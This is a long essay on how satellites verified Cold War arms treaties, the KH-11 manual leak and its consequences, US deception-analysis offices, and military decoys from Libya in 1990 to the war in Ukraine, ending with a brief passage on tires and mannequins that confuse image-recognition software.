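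During the 1970s, the Soviet Union began to encrypt some of its telemetry. The United States wanted to stop this without revealing which channels it could intercept and which it needed. As a compromise, SALT II let each side encrypt telemetry except "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty". The treaty did not list which measurements had to stay unencrypted. Graybeal defended the vagueness because a precise list would have exposed American methods and shown Soviet engineers what they could safely hide.

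The clause was hard to enforce for the same reason. To prove that an encrypted channel mattered, the United States would have had to explain what it could have learned from it. The Senate never ratified SALT II, although both governments said they would observe its limits, and in 1984 President Reagan publicly accused the Soviet Union of violating the encryption rule. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in July 1991, banned the encryption of telemetry, with a few exceptions, and required each side to give the other tapes of the data after every test.

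### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The clearest Soviet violation was also one of the easiest to see. It broke the ABM Treaty's rule that new early-warning radars had to be on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. A large radar deep inside the country could help guide defensive missiles. Such a radar takes years to build, so restricting its location gave the other side plenty of notice.

In the summer of 1983, American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. It stood hundreds of kilometers from the nearest border and faced northeast, across thousands of kilometers of Soviet territory. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking spacecraft, which the treaty permitted. American analysts replied that it looked almost identical to Soviet early-warning radars and pointed the wrong way for most space tracking.

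Photographs proved where the radar was and which way it faced, but the Soviet government still did not admit its purpose. In September 1987 it let three members of the US Congress walk through the unfinished buildings. The following year, *National Security Decision Directive 313*, the American instructions for a review of the treaty, published in Foreign Relations of the United States, still listed Soviet agreement to dismantle the radar as a main aim. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told parliament that the radar was an open violation of the treaty. The Soviet government abandoned the project and began to dismantle the radar. Satellites had found the radar long before it could work, but resolving the dispute took another six years and a change in Soviet politics.

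### Missiles that move

Silos were easy to count by satellite because they did not move. In 1985 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-25, an intercontinental missile carried on a truck, and it later put another type on trains. A truck can move between two satellite passes, so an analyst may miss it or count it twice. A country also has a legitimate reason to hide a mobile missile, since the missile survives an attack only if the enemy does not know where it is.

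START I dealt with this by making the owner show the missiles on request. Each side had to base its truck-mounted launchers in declared areas of no more than five square kilometers, with at most ten launchers in each. Either side could request a display up to seven times a year, and the other then had twelve hours to open the garage roofs at the chosen sites and leave the launchers in view of satellites. The treaty's ban on concealment expressly exempted missile bases and the surrounding deployment areas, so the owner could use camouflage there between displays.

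Displays could not reveal undeclared missiles, so START I added serial numbers for mobile missiles, permanent monitors at the gates of plants that assembled them, and short-notice inspections. The two governments had first accepted inspections of this kind in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. They could now focus their satellites on finding launchers outside the declared areas, where one confirmed sighting would be evidence of cheating.

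### A weapons program in ordinary buildings

The Biological Weapons Convention, also from 1972, banned the development and production of biological weapons but had none of these aids. It provided for no inspections and did not forbid concealment. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its weapons program, largely through Biopreparat, an organization with tens of thousands of workers that the government presented as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines.

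American satellites photographed several of the program's sites. The buildings included fermentation halls, cold stores and animal houses. Vaccine manufacturers need these too, so the buildings were not evidence of weapons work, however sharp the picture. Biopreparat also made some civilian products, which gave the deliveries and the workforce an innocent explanation.

In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Western experts argued about that story for more than a decade. Western governments learned the scale of Biopreparat only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. American and British teams visited four sites in January 1991, and in 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the program had existed.

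### How much a monitor must catch

Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, argued that verification of SALT II was adequate if the United States could detect, in time to respond, any cheating large enough to affect the military balance. Like other supporters of the treaty, he did not claim that the United States could catch every violation. Graybeal added that cheating would set a state back even if it went unnoticed, because a state that could not test its weapons normally would get them later and trust them less.

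Brown's standard is easier to meet because a large violation involves more sites, and each site gives a monitor another chance to detect it, just as each additional satellite pass does. If satellites had a 5 percent chance each year of spotting any one illegal silo, independently of the rest, they would probably miss a single silo in a given year but almost certainly spot at least one of a hundred.

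Critics doubted that anyone could know the true odds. Amrom Katz, a reconnaissance specialist who had worked at the US arms control agency, remarked that the United States had never found anything the Soviet Union had successfully hidden. Perry worried more about time. A new intercontinental missile took four to eight years to develop and deploy, but cruise and mobile missiles could be ready sooner and with less digging. He thought satellites might no longer be enough and that negotiators might have to ask for inspections again, as they did a decade later. Harris objected that negotiators chose limits because satellites could check them, even when other things, such as warhead accuracy, mattered more.

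The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence took a position between the two camps in 1979. It had high or fairly high confidence that the United States could monitor most of the limits on weapon numbers, less confidence about the limits on weapon capabilities, and low confidence about a few provisions. It still concluded that the treaty helped monitoring, because without one the Soviet Union would be free to hide whatever it liked.

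Brown had the stronger argument on silos and large radars, but his standard failed for Biopreparat because the chances of detection there were not independent. The same cover story explained every building, so a hundred fermentation halls revealed no more than one. The violation was large enough to matter by anyone's standard, yet satellites could not establish it in nearly two decades.

Graybeal thought Soviet uncertainty about what American sensors could detect was one of the best deterrents to cheating. "They know too much already," he told the senators in September 1979, a year and a half after a former CIA clerk sold the Soviet Union a manual for the KH-11.

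## Leaked satellite secrets and the countermeasures that followed, 1976 to 2019

The former clerk, William Kampiles, sold a manual for the KH-11, which the Soviet Union had apparently not recognized as a photographic satellite. American officials said that for about a year before the sale, Soviet crews hid equipment from the photographic satellites they knew about, but not from the KH-11. Within nine months of the sale, officials reported that the crews were hiding weapons from the KH-11 too.

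If the story is true, it is close to a natural experiment, because Soviet knowledge of the camera changed while the camera stayed the same, and the older satellites serve as a comparison. But most of the evidence comes from American officials who had their own reasons for telling the story, and some parts are much better supported than others.

### A satellite that did not look like a camera

The United States launched the first KH-11 on 19 December 1976 and declared it operational on 20 January 1977, according to The Space Review's *The long road to near-real-time satellite reconnaissance*. It used the same kind of rocket as the KH-9, or "Big Bird", a film satellite that Soviet trackers already knew took pictures. But the KH-11 stayed at least 165 miles above the ground, while the KH-9 normally descended to a little over 100 miles, according to the website Weapons and Warfare.

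The KH-11 also dropped no film. It sent its pictures up to a relay satellite on a frequency that the atmosphere blocks, so nobody on the ground could detect its transmissions as it flew over. If Soviet analysts identified camera satellites by their low orbits and falling film capsules, they were looking for signs that the KH-11 did not give.

The claim that the Soviets misjudged the KH-11 rests on two main accounts. In the Washington Post article *Soviets Learned of Spy Satellite From U.S. Manual*, Wilson (1978) quoted unnamed officials who said the Soviets had "misclassified" the satellite as non-photographic and had not bothered to hide sensitive weapons from it. The other account is by Craig Covault, space technology editor of Aviation Week magazine, who by early 1977 had worked out roughly what the satellite was from its orbit, its rocket's lifting power and tips from engineers and military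 staff.

Covault writes in *The Inside Story of How Aviation Week's Decision to Sit on One* that General David Jones, then acting chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called him to the Pentagon and asked him not to publish. Jones said intercepted conversations showed that the Soviets thought the KH-11 was an advanced weather satellite. He said they were leaving missile silo doors open and new aircraft uncovered as it passed, and the United States was seeing details of the warheads on Soviet missiles for the first time.

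The Soviets probably did misclassify the satellite, since the officials' version is specific and Jones gave Covault his version before there was any spy case to explain. Covault was in the room, but he wrote this account decades later, and Jones was trying to talk him out of a story. U.S. Naval Institute Proceedings (1980) observed that nobody outside the two countries' intelligence services could judge whether the Soviets had been fooled. Soviet trackers had large telescopes and radio receivers, and a space writer, Anthony Kenden, suggested in early 1978 that the odd orbit might belong to a new type of satellite. But his article appeared more than a year after the launch, and Covault had help from Americans who knew the technology.

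It would have been very valuable. The satellite had been in service for thirteen months when the manual was sold. At about one daylight pass a day, the KH-11 would have flown over each site roughly 400 times in that period, sometimes above cloud, with nobody below taking precautions.

### The sale in Athens

The evidence for the sale is much stronger, because prosecutors had to prove it in court. Kampiles worked from March to November 1977 as a watch officer at CIA headquarters, where he monitored incoming reports and sat near a file containing Copy 155 of the KH-11 manual. *United States v. Kampiles* (1979), the Seventh Circuit appeals court's ruling, sets out the charges. On 23 February 1978 he gave the first section to Michael Zavali, a Soviet military attaché in Athens, and on 2 March he delivered the other seven. Zavali paid him $3,000.

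Kampiles wrote to a CIA acquaintance that he had tricked a Soviet officer into believing he still worked for the agency, and the CIA invited him to Washington to talk about it. On 15 August, after an FBI agent told him he had failed two lie detector tests, he confessed to selling the manual. At his trial he went back to his earlier story and said he had handed over only harmless material. Airline tickets, a bank deposit and the CIA's failure to find Copy 155 supported the confession, though no independent witness had seen the handover. The jury convicted him that November, and the judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison.

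The trial did not establish when the Soviets first learned about the satellite. The FBI had been investigating a KH-11 security breach before it questioned Kampiles, and the judge kept the details of that inquiry secret. According to *CIA Employee Convicted of Espionage*, a news report of the verdict, the CIA had made 350 copies of the manual, and Kampiles's lawyer said 17 were missing. Soviet intelligence had the information by March 1978 but could have had some of it earlier.

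### What the Soviets hid afterwards

The evidence that the Soviets then changed their behavior is weaker. Wilson's officials said in November 1978 that since getting the manual, the Soviets had been moving some weapons out of the camera's range as it passed over certain points. They did not say how many weapons were moved, where, or when the practice began, and they stressed that they could not be sure the manual was the only reason.

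By then the Soviets had other ways to learn about the KH-11. The FBI announced Kampiles's arrest in August, and Aviation Week published its first short article on the satellite on 28 August. President Carter publicly acknowledged the photographic satellites on 1 October. These events could explain hiding that began in the fall, but not in the spring.

Unnamed officials had also been unreliable earlier in the case. In August, Marro reported in the Washington Star that several government sources said the stolen manual described Big Bird, the older satellite.

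The officials' account is still plausible, because hiding from known satellites was routine for both sides. Wilson gives the example of the *Glomar Explorer*, the ship the CIA used to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine. Its crew waited until Soviet satellites were out of photographic range before lowering a steel cable through an opening in the hull. Soviet bases that already covered their aircraft when the KH-9 passed overhead needed only the KH-11's pass times to hide them from it too.

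Someone still had to give the bases those times. When Covault told the White House in the summer of 1978 that Aviation Week would now publish, Admiral Dan Murphy objected that the manual might not have gone to many people in the Soviet military. Covault took out a pocket calculator and replied that if he and a colleague could work out what the satellite was doing with it, Soviet intelligence could certainly do so with the manual. But Murphy had a point, because Soviet intelligence might have limited the manual's circulation to protect its source, leaving missile bases in Kazakhstan unaware of when to close their silo doors. Aviation Week published, but at first it did not mention the relay satellites, and it did not describe them in full until April 1990.

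American officials disagreed about the damage. Intelligence officers called it a disaster, while members of the Carter administration said the country could still monitor arms agreements. The administration was about to ask the Senate to approve SALT II, so it had a reason to sound calm. But both sides could be right, because the Soviets could move an SS-20 mobile missile or a Backfire bomber out of view, but not the silos and submarines that the treaty mainly counted.

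### Boyce, Lee and Prime

Other spies exposed satellites that intercepted signals. Christopher Boyce was a clerk at TRW, a California company that built them. He took secret documents from work, and his friend Andrew Daulton Lee sold them to Soviet officers in Mexico City until authorities arrested both men in January 1977. Geoffrey Prime, a Russian-language linguist at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, also passed secrets to the Soviet Union for years. He went to prison in 1982.

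In 1982 and 1983, a small team from the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the NSA reviewed the Kampiles, Boyce and Lee, and Prime cases to assess what the Soviets could now hide from American satellites or fake. According to Bruce, the review documented how the Soviets had learned about the standard American collection methods through espionage, and officials believed serious press leaks had added to that knowledge. The officials used these findings to argue for new collection programs that fewer people would know about.

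Bruce began working on deception at the CIA soon after the review, but he wrote about it decades later without access to the classified records. His account explains why officials were worried but gives no examples of equipment that the Soviets hid because of Boyce, Lee or Prime. The encryption of Soviet telemetry in the 1970s could have been a response to their leaks, though Soviet engineers might simply have assumed that somebody was listening.

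### Photographs in print

In 1984 Samuel Morison, a civilian analyst in US naval intelligence, gave the British magazine Jane's Defence Weekly three KH-11 satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier under construction. The magazine published them, and a jury convicted Morison of espionage and theft the following year. The Fourth Circuit appeals court upheld the conviction in 1988 in *United States v. Morison*. The Washington Post, CBS, the New York Times and many other news organizations took part in the case because they feared for their own sources.

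The Soviets had owned the KH-11 manual for six years by then, so the photographs gave away much less than they would have in 1977. Engineers could still have used them to measure how the camera actually performed on one occasion, including the smallest object it captured and how far to the side it was pointed, because the manual described only what the camera should be able to do. But the Soviets could probably have done little with this information at the shipyard, since they could not hide an aircraft carrier during a ten-minute satellite pass.

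On 30 August 2019, President Trump published a very sharp photograph of an Iranian rocket launch site. The Space Review's *Intersections in real time* recounts that satellite hobbyists quickly traced the photograph to a satellite launched in 2011, a descendant of the KH-11.

Such an identification takes only some geometry and a list of orbits. A circular launch pad photographed from an angle looks like an ellipse. Dividing the ellipse's short axis by its long axis gives the cosine of the angle between the camera's line of sight and the vertical:

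cos θ = short axis ÷ long axis

If the ellipse's short axis is 0.7 times its long one, the satellite was about 45 degrees from straight overhead. The direction of the ellipse narrows down where in the sky the satellite was, and the shadows show the Sun's position, which gives the time of day. Hobbyists can then check which of the satellites they track was in that part of the sky at that time.

Hobbyists already knew the satellite's orbit, so the president did not give it away. One amateur has photographed a sister satellite, launched in 2005, from the ground. The president did reveal the quality of the picture, which showed Iran and everyone else how much detail such satellites could capture in practice. That might persuade a government to cover smaller objects, but Iran could already have worked out from the orbit when to cover them.

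### The argument over leaks

Bruce became one of Washington's strongest advocates of punishing leaks. In 2002 he told an audience that the government should do whatever it took to stop them, even "sending SWAT teams into journalists' homes", as AlterNet's *Escalating Secrecy Wars* (2003) reported. He made his case more fully in The Washington Times' *Media Leaks Hinder Intelligence Gathering* (2007), arguing that a newspaper gives a secret to every government, not just the one a spy would sell it to. He quoted Stanislav Lunev, a former Russian military intelligence officer, who had been amazed at how often he found very sensitive information in American newspapers.

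Bruce wrote that the press had published hundreds of damaging leaks about the CIA in ten years, and many dozens about the agency that runs the spy satellites. Foreign governments used the leaks to develop countermeasures, and the United States never recovered some of the sources it lost. American intelligence officers learned the same view in training. In a preface to Ross's *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, a 2011 book on leaks, officials from a government course on deception wrote that the better an adversary understands American collection, the "more effective and motivated" it will be in hiding and deceiving.

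One reply is that officials routinely disclose secrets when it suits them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Some Unauthorized Disclosures of Classified Info Are Routine* gives the example of General Jones, who confirmed one of the country's most sensitive programs to Covault, a reporter with no security clearance. Jones thanked Covault for holding the story by arranging secret briefings on the Soviet space program. At one, Covault learned that the Soviet Union was building a space shuttle, which Aviation Week revealed in March 1978.

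Kenneth Bacon, the Pentagon's press secretary, said in 2000 that he often referred to classified information when answering reporters. He and other officials quietly opposed a bill that year to outlaw all unauthorized disclosures, and President Clinton vetoed it. Diplomats disclose secrets too. In 1995 they confronted India with satellite evidence that it was preparing for a nuclear test. Congress later required officials to notify it when they authorized the release of classified intelligence to the media, but the government's account of those releases is classified, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Report on Disclosures to the Media is Classified*.

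Critics also object that officials ask the public to take the damage on trust. In August 1978, before Kampiles went to trial, *'Irreparable Harm' Seen in Sale of CIA Data to Russ* (1978) reported a high-ranking official's claim that Kampiles had done the country "irreparable harm", and the official's worry that a prosecution might mean releasing secrets. The trial judge refused to give reporters even the censored copy of the manual that the jury saw. The U.S. Naval Institute Proceedings pointed out that this kept from Americans a manual the Soviets had already bought. Bruce himself conceded that nearly all the compelling evidence of harm was secret and that nobody could measure the damage from each leak.

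The KH-11 case gives some support to both sides. Aviation Week had the story in early 1977. If it had published, the Soviets could have read in a magazine what they later paid $3,000 for, and the United States might have lost a year of unguarded pictures. That possibility supports Bruce's argument. But the magazine kept the secret when Jones explained why it mattered, and the Soviets bought it from Kampiles, a CIA employee. The best public evidence that disclosure leads to hiding therefore comes from espionage, and it is little help in judging how much harm the hundreds of press leaks on Bruce's list did.

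Ross thought the tension between secrecy and the public's right to know could not be "solved", only managed better, according to a summary of his book in the Federation of American Scientists' *Leaks, National Security, and Freedom of the Press* (2012). Bruce grew more pessimistic. After Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden had released huge collections of classified files, he argued in *Is the Classified Information Paradigm Beyond Repair?* that the US government was "demonstrably unable" to protect its secrets. An agency that accepts this has to design its sensors assuming the other side will learn how they work, and it needs analysts who look for signs of hiding.

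### The offices that looked for deception

The United States had very few such analysts in 1978. American intelligence had produced occasional studies of Soviet deception since 1946, but only a small Air Force group worked on it full time. That changed after William Casey, a wartime intelligence officer with a passion for the subject, became director of the CIA in 1981. President Reagan, his national security staff and the Senate's intelligence committee all pushed the agencies to do more. In October 1983 Reagan declared in a directive that the Soviets had a program to counter Western satellites and listening posts, and he ordered the agencies to train people to analyze it.

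The CIA had set up its own group in 1982, four years after Kampiles sold the manual. The group had fewer than ten analysts, who began by working out what foreign governments might hide or fake after each loss of a technical secret. An interagency committee followed in 1984 and a seven-day training course in 1985.

Many intelligence officers thought all this was a mistake. In 1984 the group held a two-day conference for about 75 senior people, whom Bruce sorted into "believers", "non-believers" and "agnostics". Everyone accepted that Soviet troops hid their tanks, but they disagreed about whether the Soviet Union had ever deceived the United States on a grand scale, or could do so. The director of the NSA and the CIA's chief of counterintelligence were among the skeptics, and few people changed their minds.

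The skeptics had good reason to be wary. James Angleton, who ran CIA counterintelligence from 1954 to 1974, had believed that Soviet deception was pervasive. His suspicions damaged the agency's operations and left it arguing for years over whether the defector Yuri Nosenko was genuine. An analyst who sees deception everywhere can do as much harm as one who never suspects it, because he can treat almost any missing evidence as confirmation.

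Casey left in January 1987 and died that May. The CIA soon broke up the deception group, moving some analysts to counterintelligence and using their positions for other work. It dropped the training course around 1991, saying nobody was interested. The interagency committee lasted until 1994 but did little.

James Woolsey, who became director in 1993, visited a CIA training site, asked about deception training and learned that there was none. He compared this to a navy that did not teach its sailors to swim. Bruce studied the agencies' capabilities for Woolsey's staff and found that they had declined dramatically. In 1994 Woolsey ordered the agencies to rebuild them under a new Foreign Denial and Deception Committee, with Bruce as its executive secretary. Newt Gingrich, who became Speaker of the House in January 1995, had asked for briefings on the subject and helped keep up pressure from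 Congress.

The new committee tested materials that other states might use for camouflage, and the satellite agency taught its staff how orbits help people on the ground hide. From 2002 the committee also sponsored a graduate program, which began with 12 students and produced more than 750 graduates before it ended in 2015. But Bruce thinks the analysis itself peaked in the early 2000s and was "near comatose" within a year or two of the 2002 failure over Iraq's weapons.

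He gives several reasons for the decline. Terrorism seemed more urgent, and managers never knew where in the organization to put deception specialists. Some people also said that every analyst should be a deception analyst, which became an argument for having no specialists. The specialists were unpopular too, because uncovering a successful deception meant showing that colleagues had fallen for it.

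Bruce helped build both sets of offices, so he is hardly neutral. He admits there are reasonable arguments against spending more, because major deceptions are rare and the people who run the sensors can deal with ordinary hiding. But agencies forget how to handle rare events. Both times, the specialists lost their place within about a decade, once the officials who had championed them moved on.

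## Decoys and staged damage, from Libya in 1990 to the war in Ukraine

Shortly before the CIA dropped its deception course, a recent graduate used methods from the course to expose a faked disaster. Libya had built a chemical plant at Rabta, about 40 miles south of Tripoli, and said it made only medicines. The United States believed it made chemical weapons. Smoke rose over the site in March 1990, a week after reports that the Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi, had ordered the plant to start up. The news agency JTA relayed reports that fire had totally destroyed the plant. Libya blamed Israel, the United States and West Germany, which all denied involvement. An unknown group in Cairo claimed responsibility.

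The plant was intact. According to Bruce, the Libyans had painted burn marks on the walls, burned tires to make smoke and sent ambulances to suggest casualties. American intelligence had already reported the fire as real. The CIA analyst corrected this by testing the evidence against several explanations at once, a method called analysis of competing hypotheses. Smoke, dark walls and ambulances fit both a real fire and a staged one. To tell which it was, an analyst needed evidence that would differ between the two, such as a collapsed roof or a halt in deliveries. Bruce does not reveal which observation settled the matter, but says the analysis drew on several kinds of intelligence.

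Bruce helped teach the first version of the course, so he had a reason to praise its graduate. But the correction embarrassed the agency that published it, which makes the story easier to believe. Libya had good reason to stage the fire, because other countries would see less need to bomb or inspect a site that looked destroyed.

### What a decoy has to copy

A decoy only has to look real at the level of detail recorded by the sensors pointed at it. HIMARS, an American truck-mounted rocket launcher, is about 7 meters long and 2.4 meters wide. In a satellite photograph with pixels 30 centimeters across, it covers about 23 by 8 pixels, fewer than 200 in total, and a wooden model of the right size can look convincing. In a drone image with 5-centimeter pixels, the same truck covers nearly 7,000 pixels, so the model has to be much better made.

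Other sensors require the decoy to copy other things.

| What the monitor observes | What a decoy must copy | What may give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Shape, in photographs | Size, outline, color and height | A missing or misshapen shadow |
| Heat | A warm engine that cools after use | Heat that never changes, or none |
| Radar return | The echo of a large metal object | One bright point where a vehicle would show several |
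| Radio traffic | The messages and radar signals of a working unit | Silence, or repetitive traffic |
| Surroundings | Wheel tracks, deliveries and people at work | Untouched ground around a heavy vehicle |

A decoy's surroundings are the most tedious part to fake because someone has to keep working on them. A builder can finish a wooden launcher in a workshop, but to be convincing, it also has to move now and then, and the site has to show signs that a crew is being fed. The absence of tracks around a launcher is as informative as the tracks that led American analysts to a missile tent in Cuba.

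### When a decoy pays

A decoy pays for itself if it draws weapons worth more than it cost. Let D be the full cost of the decoy, including transport and crew, W the value of the weapons used in an attack on it, and p the chance that it draws such an attack. The owner comes out ahead on average when

p × W > D

Suppose, using invented prices, that a wooden decoy launcher costs $20,000 and the enemy attacks launchers with $1 million cruise missiles. If the decoy has more than a 2 percent chance of drawing a missile, it costs the enemy more on average than it cost to build. If the enemy switches to $1,000 drones, the decoy has to draw more than twenty of them to do the same.

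A decoy also protects the real equipment. If an enemy cannot tell 16 real launchers from 48 false ones and picks targets at random, only a quarter of its shots will go toward a real launcher. The enemy loses time too, because an analyst has to study each false target and an aircraft may have to fly out to look at it. Attacking a decoy can also be dangerous because, as DW points out, it reveals where the shooter is.

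### The hunt for Iraq's mobile missiles

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired modified Scuds, Soviet-designed ballistic missiles, at Israel and Saudi Arabia. Many of the launchers were trucks. The American-led coalition flew 2,493 sorties against Scud targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two*. Coalition aircrews reported destroying about 80 mobile launchers, and special forces claimed about 20 more.

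The Gulf War Air Power Survey, which the US Air Force commissioned, could not confirm that coalition aircraft had destroyed even one mobile Scud launcher. Its 1993 summary report, which PBS Frontline's *ss-1 scud* quotes at length, concluded that most and perhaps all of the objects hit were decoys, other vehicles or other objects that resembled launchers. The US Department of Defense's *Scud Oxidizer Incidents* repeats the finding. Aircrews could not distinguish a launcher's heat and radar signatures from those of a tanker truck, so Iraq's ordinary traffic also provided false targets.

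The Iraqi crews also gave pilots very little time. They launched more than 80 percent of the missiles at night, from sites they had surveyed beforehand and that the coalition had not identified before the war. Strike aircrews saw 42 launches but found the target well enough to release a weapon in only eight cases.

A launcher could drive five miles in ten minutes, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three* explains. It could then be anywhere within a circle of about 78 square miles. After another ten minutes at the same speed, the circle would be four times as large. Roads and terrain ruled out much of that area, but aircraft still had to search the rest in the dark.

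During the war, American commanders announced that aircraft had destroyed 16 mobile launchers, far fewer than pilots had claimed. The Pentagon later conceded that the damage was less than it had thought. Iraq maintained that the coalition had hit no launchers, and Time reported that UN inspectors had no evidence to disprove this.

The hunt may still have reduced launches, since crews that spend the night hiding fire fewer missiles even if nobody hits their launchers. The Pentagon credited it with cutting launches from about five a day in the first ten days to slightly more than one a day afterward, though Iraq may have had other reasons to slow down.

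### Counting tanks in Kosovo

The same argument about wrecks and results arose eight years later over NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia. The 78-day campaign began in March 1999, when Yugoslavia's Serbian forces were driving ethnic Albanians out of Kosovo. NATO pilots usually stayed above 10,000 feet to avoid anti-aircraft fire. Serbian troops hid their armor, set out decoys and drove around in civilian cars, which NATO's rules forbade pilots to attack.

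In The Independent's *How fake guns and painting the roads fooled Nato*, a Yugoslav military official said that missile crews fired, moved the battery and left a mock-up in its place for NATO to find and bomb. If the official was telling the truth, the trick relied on NATO having correctly located a real battery there a little earlier.

At the end of the war, NATO said it had hit 110 tanks, 210 armored troop carriers and 449 artillery pieces or mortars. General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, ordered a review, and in September he lowered the figures to 93, 153 and 389. The 93 included self-propelled guns, which look much like tanks from the air. According to a British minister's answer in Hansard (2000), the record of Parliament, NATO had physical evidence for only 26 of the 93, of which 14 were tanks. It had found wrecks of only 12 of the 153 carriers.

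NATO's investigators had started with 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns, which The Independent broke down as follows:

| Result of the investigation | Reports |
|---|---|
| Wreck confirmed on site | 26 |
| Several sources supported the hit, but no wreck at the site | 67 |
| Duplicate report of another hit | 19 |
| Impossible to confirm | 60 |
| Decoy | 9 |

Known decoys therefore accounted for only 5 percent of the reports. The true share was probably higher, since some of the 60 unconfirmed strikes may also have hit decoys, and a plywood tank leaves little to find once it has burned. But double counting produced twice as many false claims as the known decoys did.

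In May 2000, Newsweek accused the US Air Force of suppressing a report that found only 14 destroyed tanks. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* replied that Newsweek had obtained a working draft of data that a NATO team collected in July 1999. General John Corley, who led the American analysis, said nobody had suppressed anything. Newsweek's figure matches the number of tank wrecks in the British answer, and the disagreement was over the 67 vehicles that NATO counted as hit without finding a wreck.

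Corley argued that the Serbs had towed damaged vehicles away. But the July team found no drag marks, and the departing Yugoslav units took many undamaged vehicles with them. In a letter in Air & Space Forces Magazine, a critic wrote that pilots had used 956 munitions against the tanks, only 40 of them guided. That is about 37 munitions for each confirmed wreck. The critic also quoted the team's view that pilots had probably mistaken other military vehicles, and even civilian ones, for armor.

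The Yugoslav figures are no more reliable. General Nebojša Pavković, who commanded the army in Kosovo, admitted losing seven tanks, half the number of wrecks NATO found. In its annual declaration under a regional arms treaty, Yugoslavia listed only nine fewer tanks in 2000 than in 1999. The wrecks show that it lost at least 14 tanks, and the true number is probably below NATO's revised total of 93, but the evidence does not narrow the range further.

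Haun (2019), in *Attacking Fielded Forces*, provides a rare comparison of a pilot's strike reports with the accounts of witnesses on the ground. He flew an A-10 attack aircraft over Kosovo in 1999 and returned in 2010 to visit six of the places he had bombed. In one village, two brothers confirmed that his missile had destroyed a self-propelled gun, and said that the Serbs or NATO troops had later towed away other damaged vehicles. Witnesses generally confirmed his reports of targets he had been able to see.

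They did not confirm that the long metal building Haun attacked on 12 May had hidden armor. He had inferred that it did because the tracks of heavy equipment led to it from empty earth banks like those that Serbian crews dug for their tanks, but this time the tracks misled him. Haun calls his evidence anecdotal, and unexploded bombs kept him away from the areas where the Serbs had placed many of their decoys.

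Haun also rejects the tank count as a measure of success, because pilots will destroy few tanks if air attacks frighten an army into hiding them. He accepts that the strikes on Serbian forces failed, but says this was because the troops kept expelling people without their tanks. He recalls that the same tactics rarely worked for more than a few days in Kosovo before the other side adapted.

### Wooden launchers and rubber jets in Ukraine

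In the summer of 2022, Ukraine built wooden copies of HIMARS and similar launchers. Russian drones spotted them and sent their positions to ships in the Black Sea, which fired Kalibr cruise missiles at the decoys. A senior Ukrainian official told The Washington Post that the decoys had drawn at least ten Kalibrs within a few weeks. The newspaper saw photographs of the decoys, but the missile count comes only from Ukraine.

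Russia's own claims lend it some support. An American diplomat remarked that Russia claimed to have hit more HIMARS than the United States had sent. The Pentagon had provided 16 and said all of them were accounted for. Russian crews may have honestly reported hits on wooden launchers, although Russian officials also often exaggerated.

Russia has also used decoys heavily. Since 2023, satellite photographs have shown the outlines of bombers painted on the concrete of Russian airfields. The paintings cost almost nothing, but they cast no shadows, and a second photograph from another angle shows that they are flat.

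By late 2026, Russia was also using inflatable aircraft, tanks and air defense systems, some of them from China, according to the Ukrainian outlet Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Chinese Inflatable Mock-Ups of Military Equipment to Distract Ukrainian Strikes* (2026). Brüggmann's *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* (2026) reports that the Chinese deliveries are growing and that the decoys are meant to attract Ukrainian drones. *120 миллионов на надувные самолеты и танки* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал, cites an estimate by The Telegraph, based on commercial trade data, that Russia has imported at least $120 million worth of inflatable decoys since February 2022.

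Spread over four and three-quarter years, that is about $25 million a year, less than a new fighter usually costs. If the whole sum went on decoys, they would pay for themselves by saving one such aircraft a year, even if the enemy never wasted a drone on them. If part of it went on other goods, the decoys would have to save even less. Rubber jets can be worth buying even if they rarely work, so Russia's continued purchases are weak evidence that they fool many people.

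Cheap attack drones have made smaller targets worth building decoys of. In November 2026, Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) reported that Russian forces were setting up mannequins as fake air defense teams along roads in occupied territory. Such decoys can work even if they draw no fire, because drone pilots may avoid the roads where they see them.

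Both sides also send decoys into the air. Russia mixes cheap foam and plywood drones into its attacks, and some carry a reflector that gives them the radar echo of a larger aircraft. The defender has only minutes to decide whether to shoot. In Life.ru's *Сначала пустышки, затем боевые дроны* (2026), a driver in a Russian air defense team said that Ukraine was increasingly sending unarmed drones to use up Russian ammunition before the armed ones came. The Russian government helps fund Life.ru.

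Decoy drones work best against defenders who fire expensive missiles. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) describes how Ukraine developed drones that shoot down other drones. With a cheaper interceptor, the defender wastes less money on each decoy, but a decoy can still occupy a crew while an armed drone gets past.

### Fooling software as well as people

Thousands of drones and satellites produce more images than any staff of photo interpreters could examine closely, so armies increasingly use software to pick out possible targets. The software learns from labeled photographs which patterns usually indicate a bomber or a launcher, so it can make mistakes that a person would not.

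Russian crews may have exploited this at their airfields. In 2023 they began laying car tires across the wings of parked bombers, which many observers took for crude armor against small drones. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tires on the wings made it hard for many image-recognition programs to identify an aircraft. A human analyst would still recognize it, and an engineer can retrain the software with pictures of bombers covered in tires.

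A decoy has the opposite task, since it has to contain enough of the right pattern for the software to select it. Miller (2026), in *Russia 'uses dummy soldiers' to fool Ukrainian drones*, raises the possibility that an AI system could mistake a mannequin for a soldier. If a person then checks the picture, the mannequin has to pass a second test, and a thermal camera adds a third. (AI-generated satellite images avoid the problem of building an object at all, by faking the picture.)

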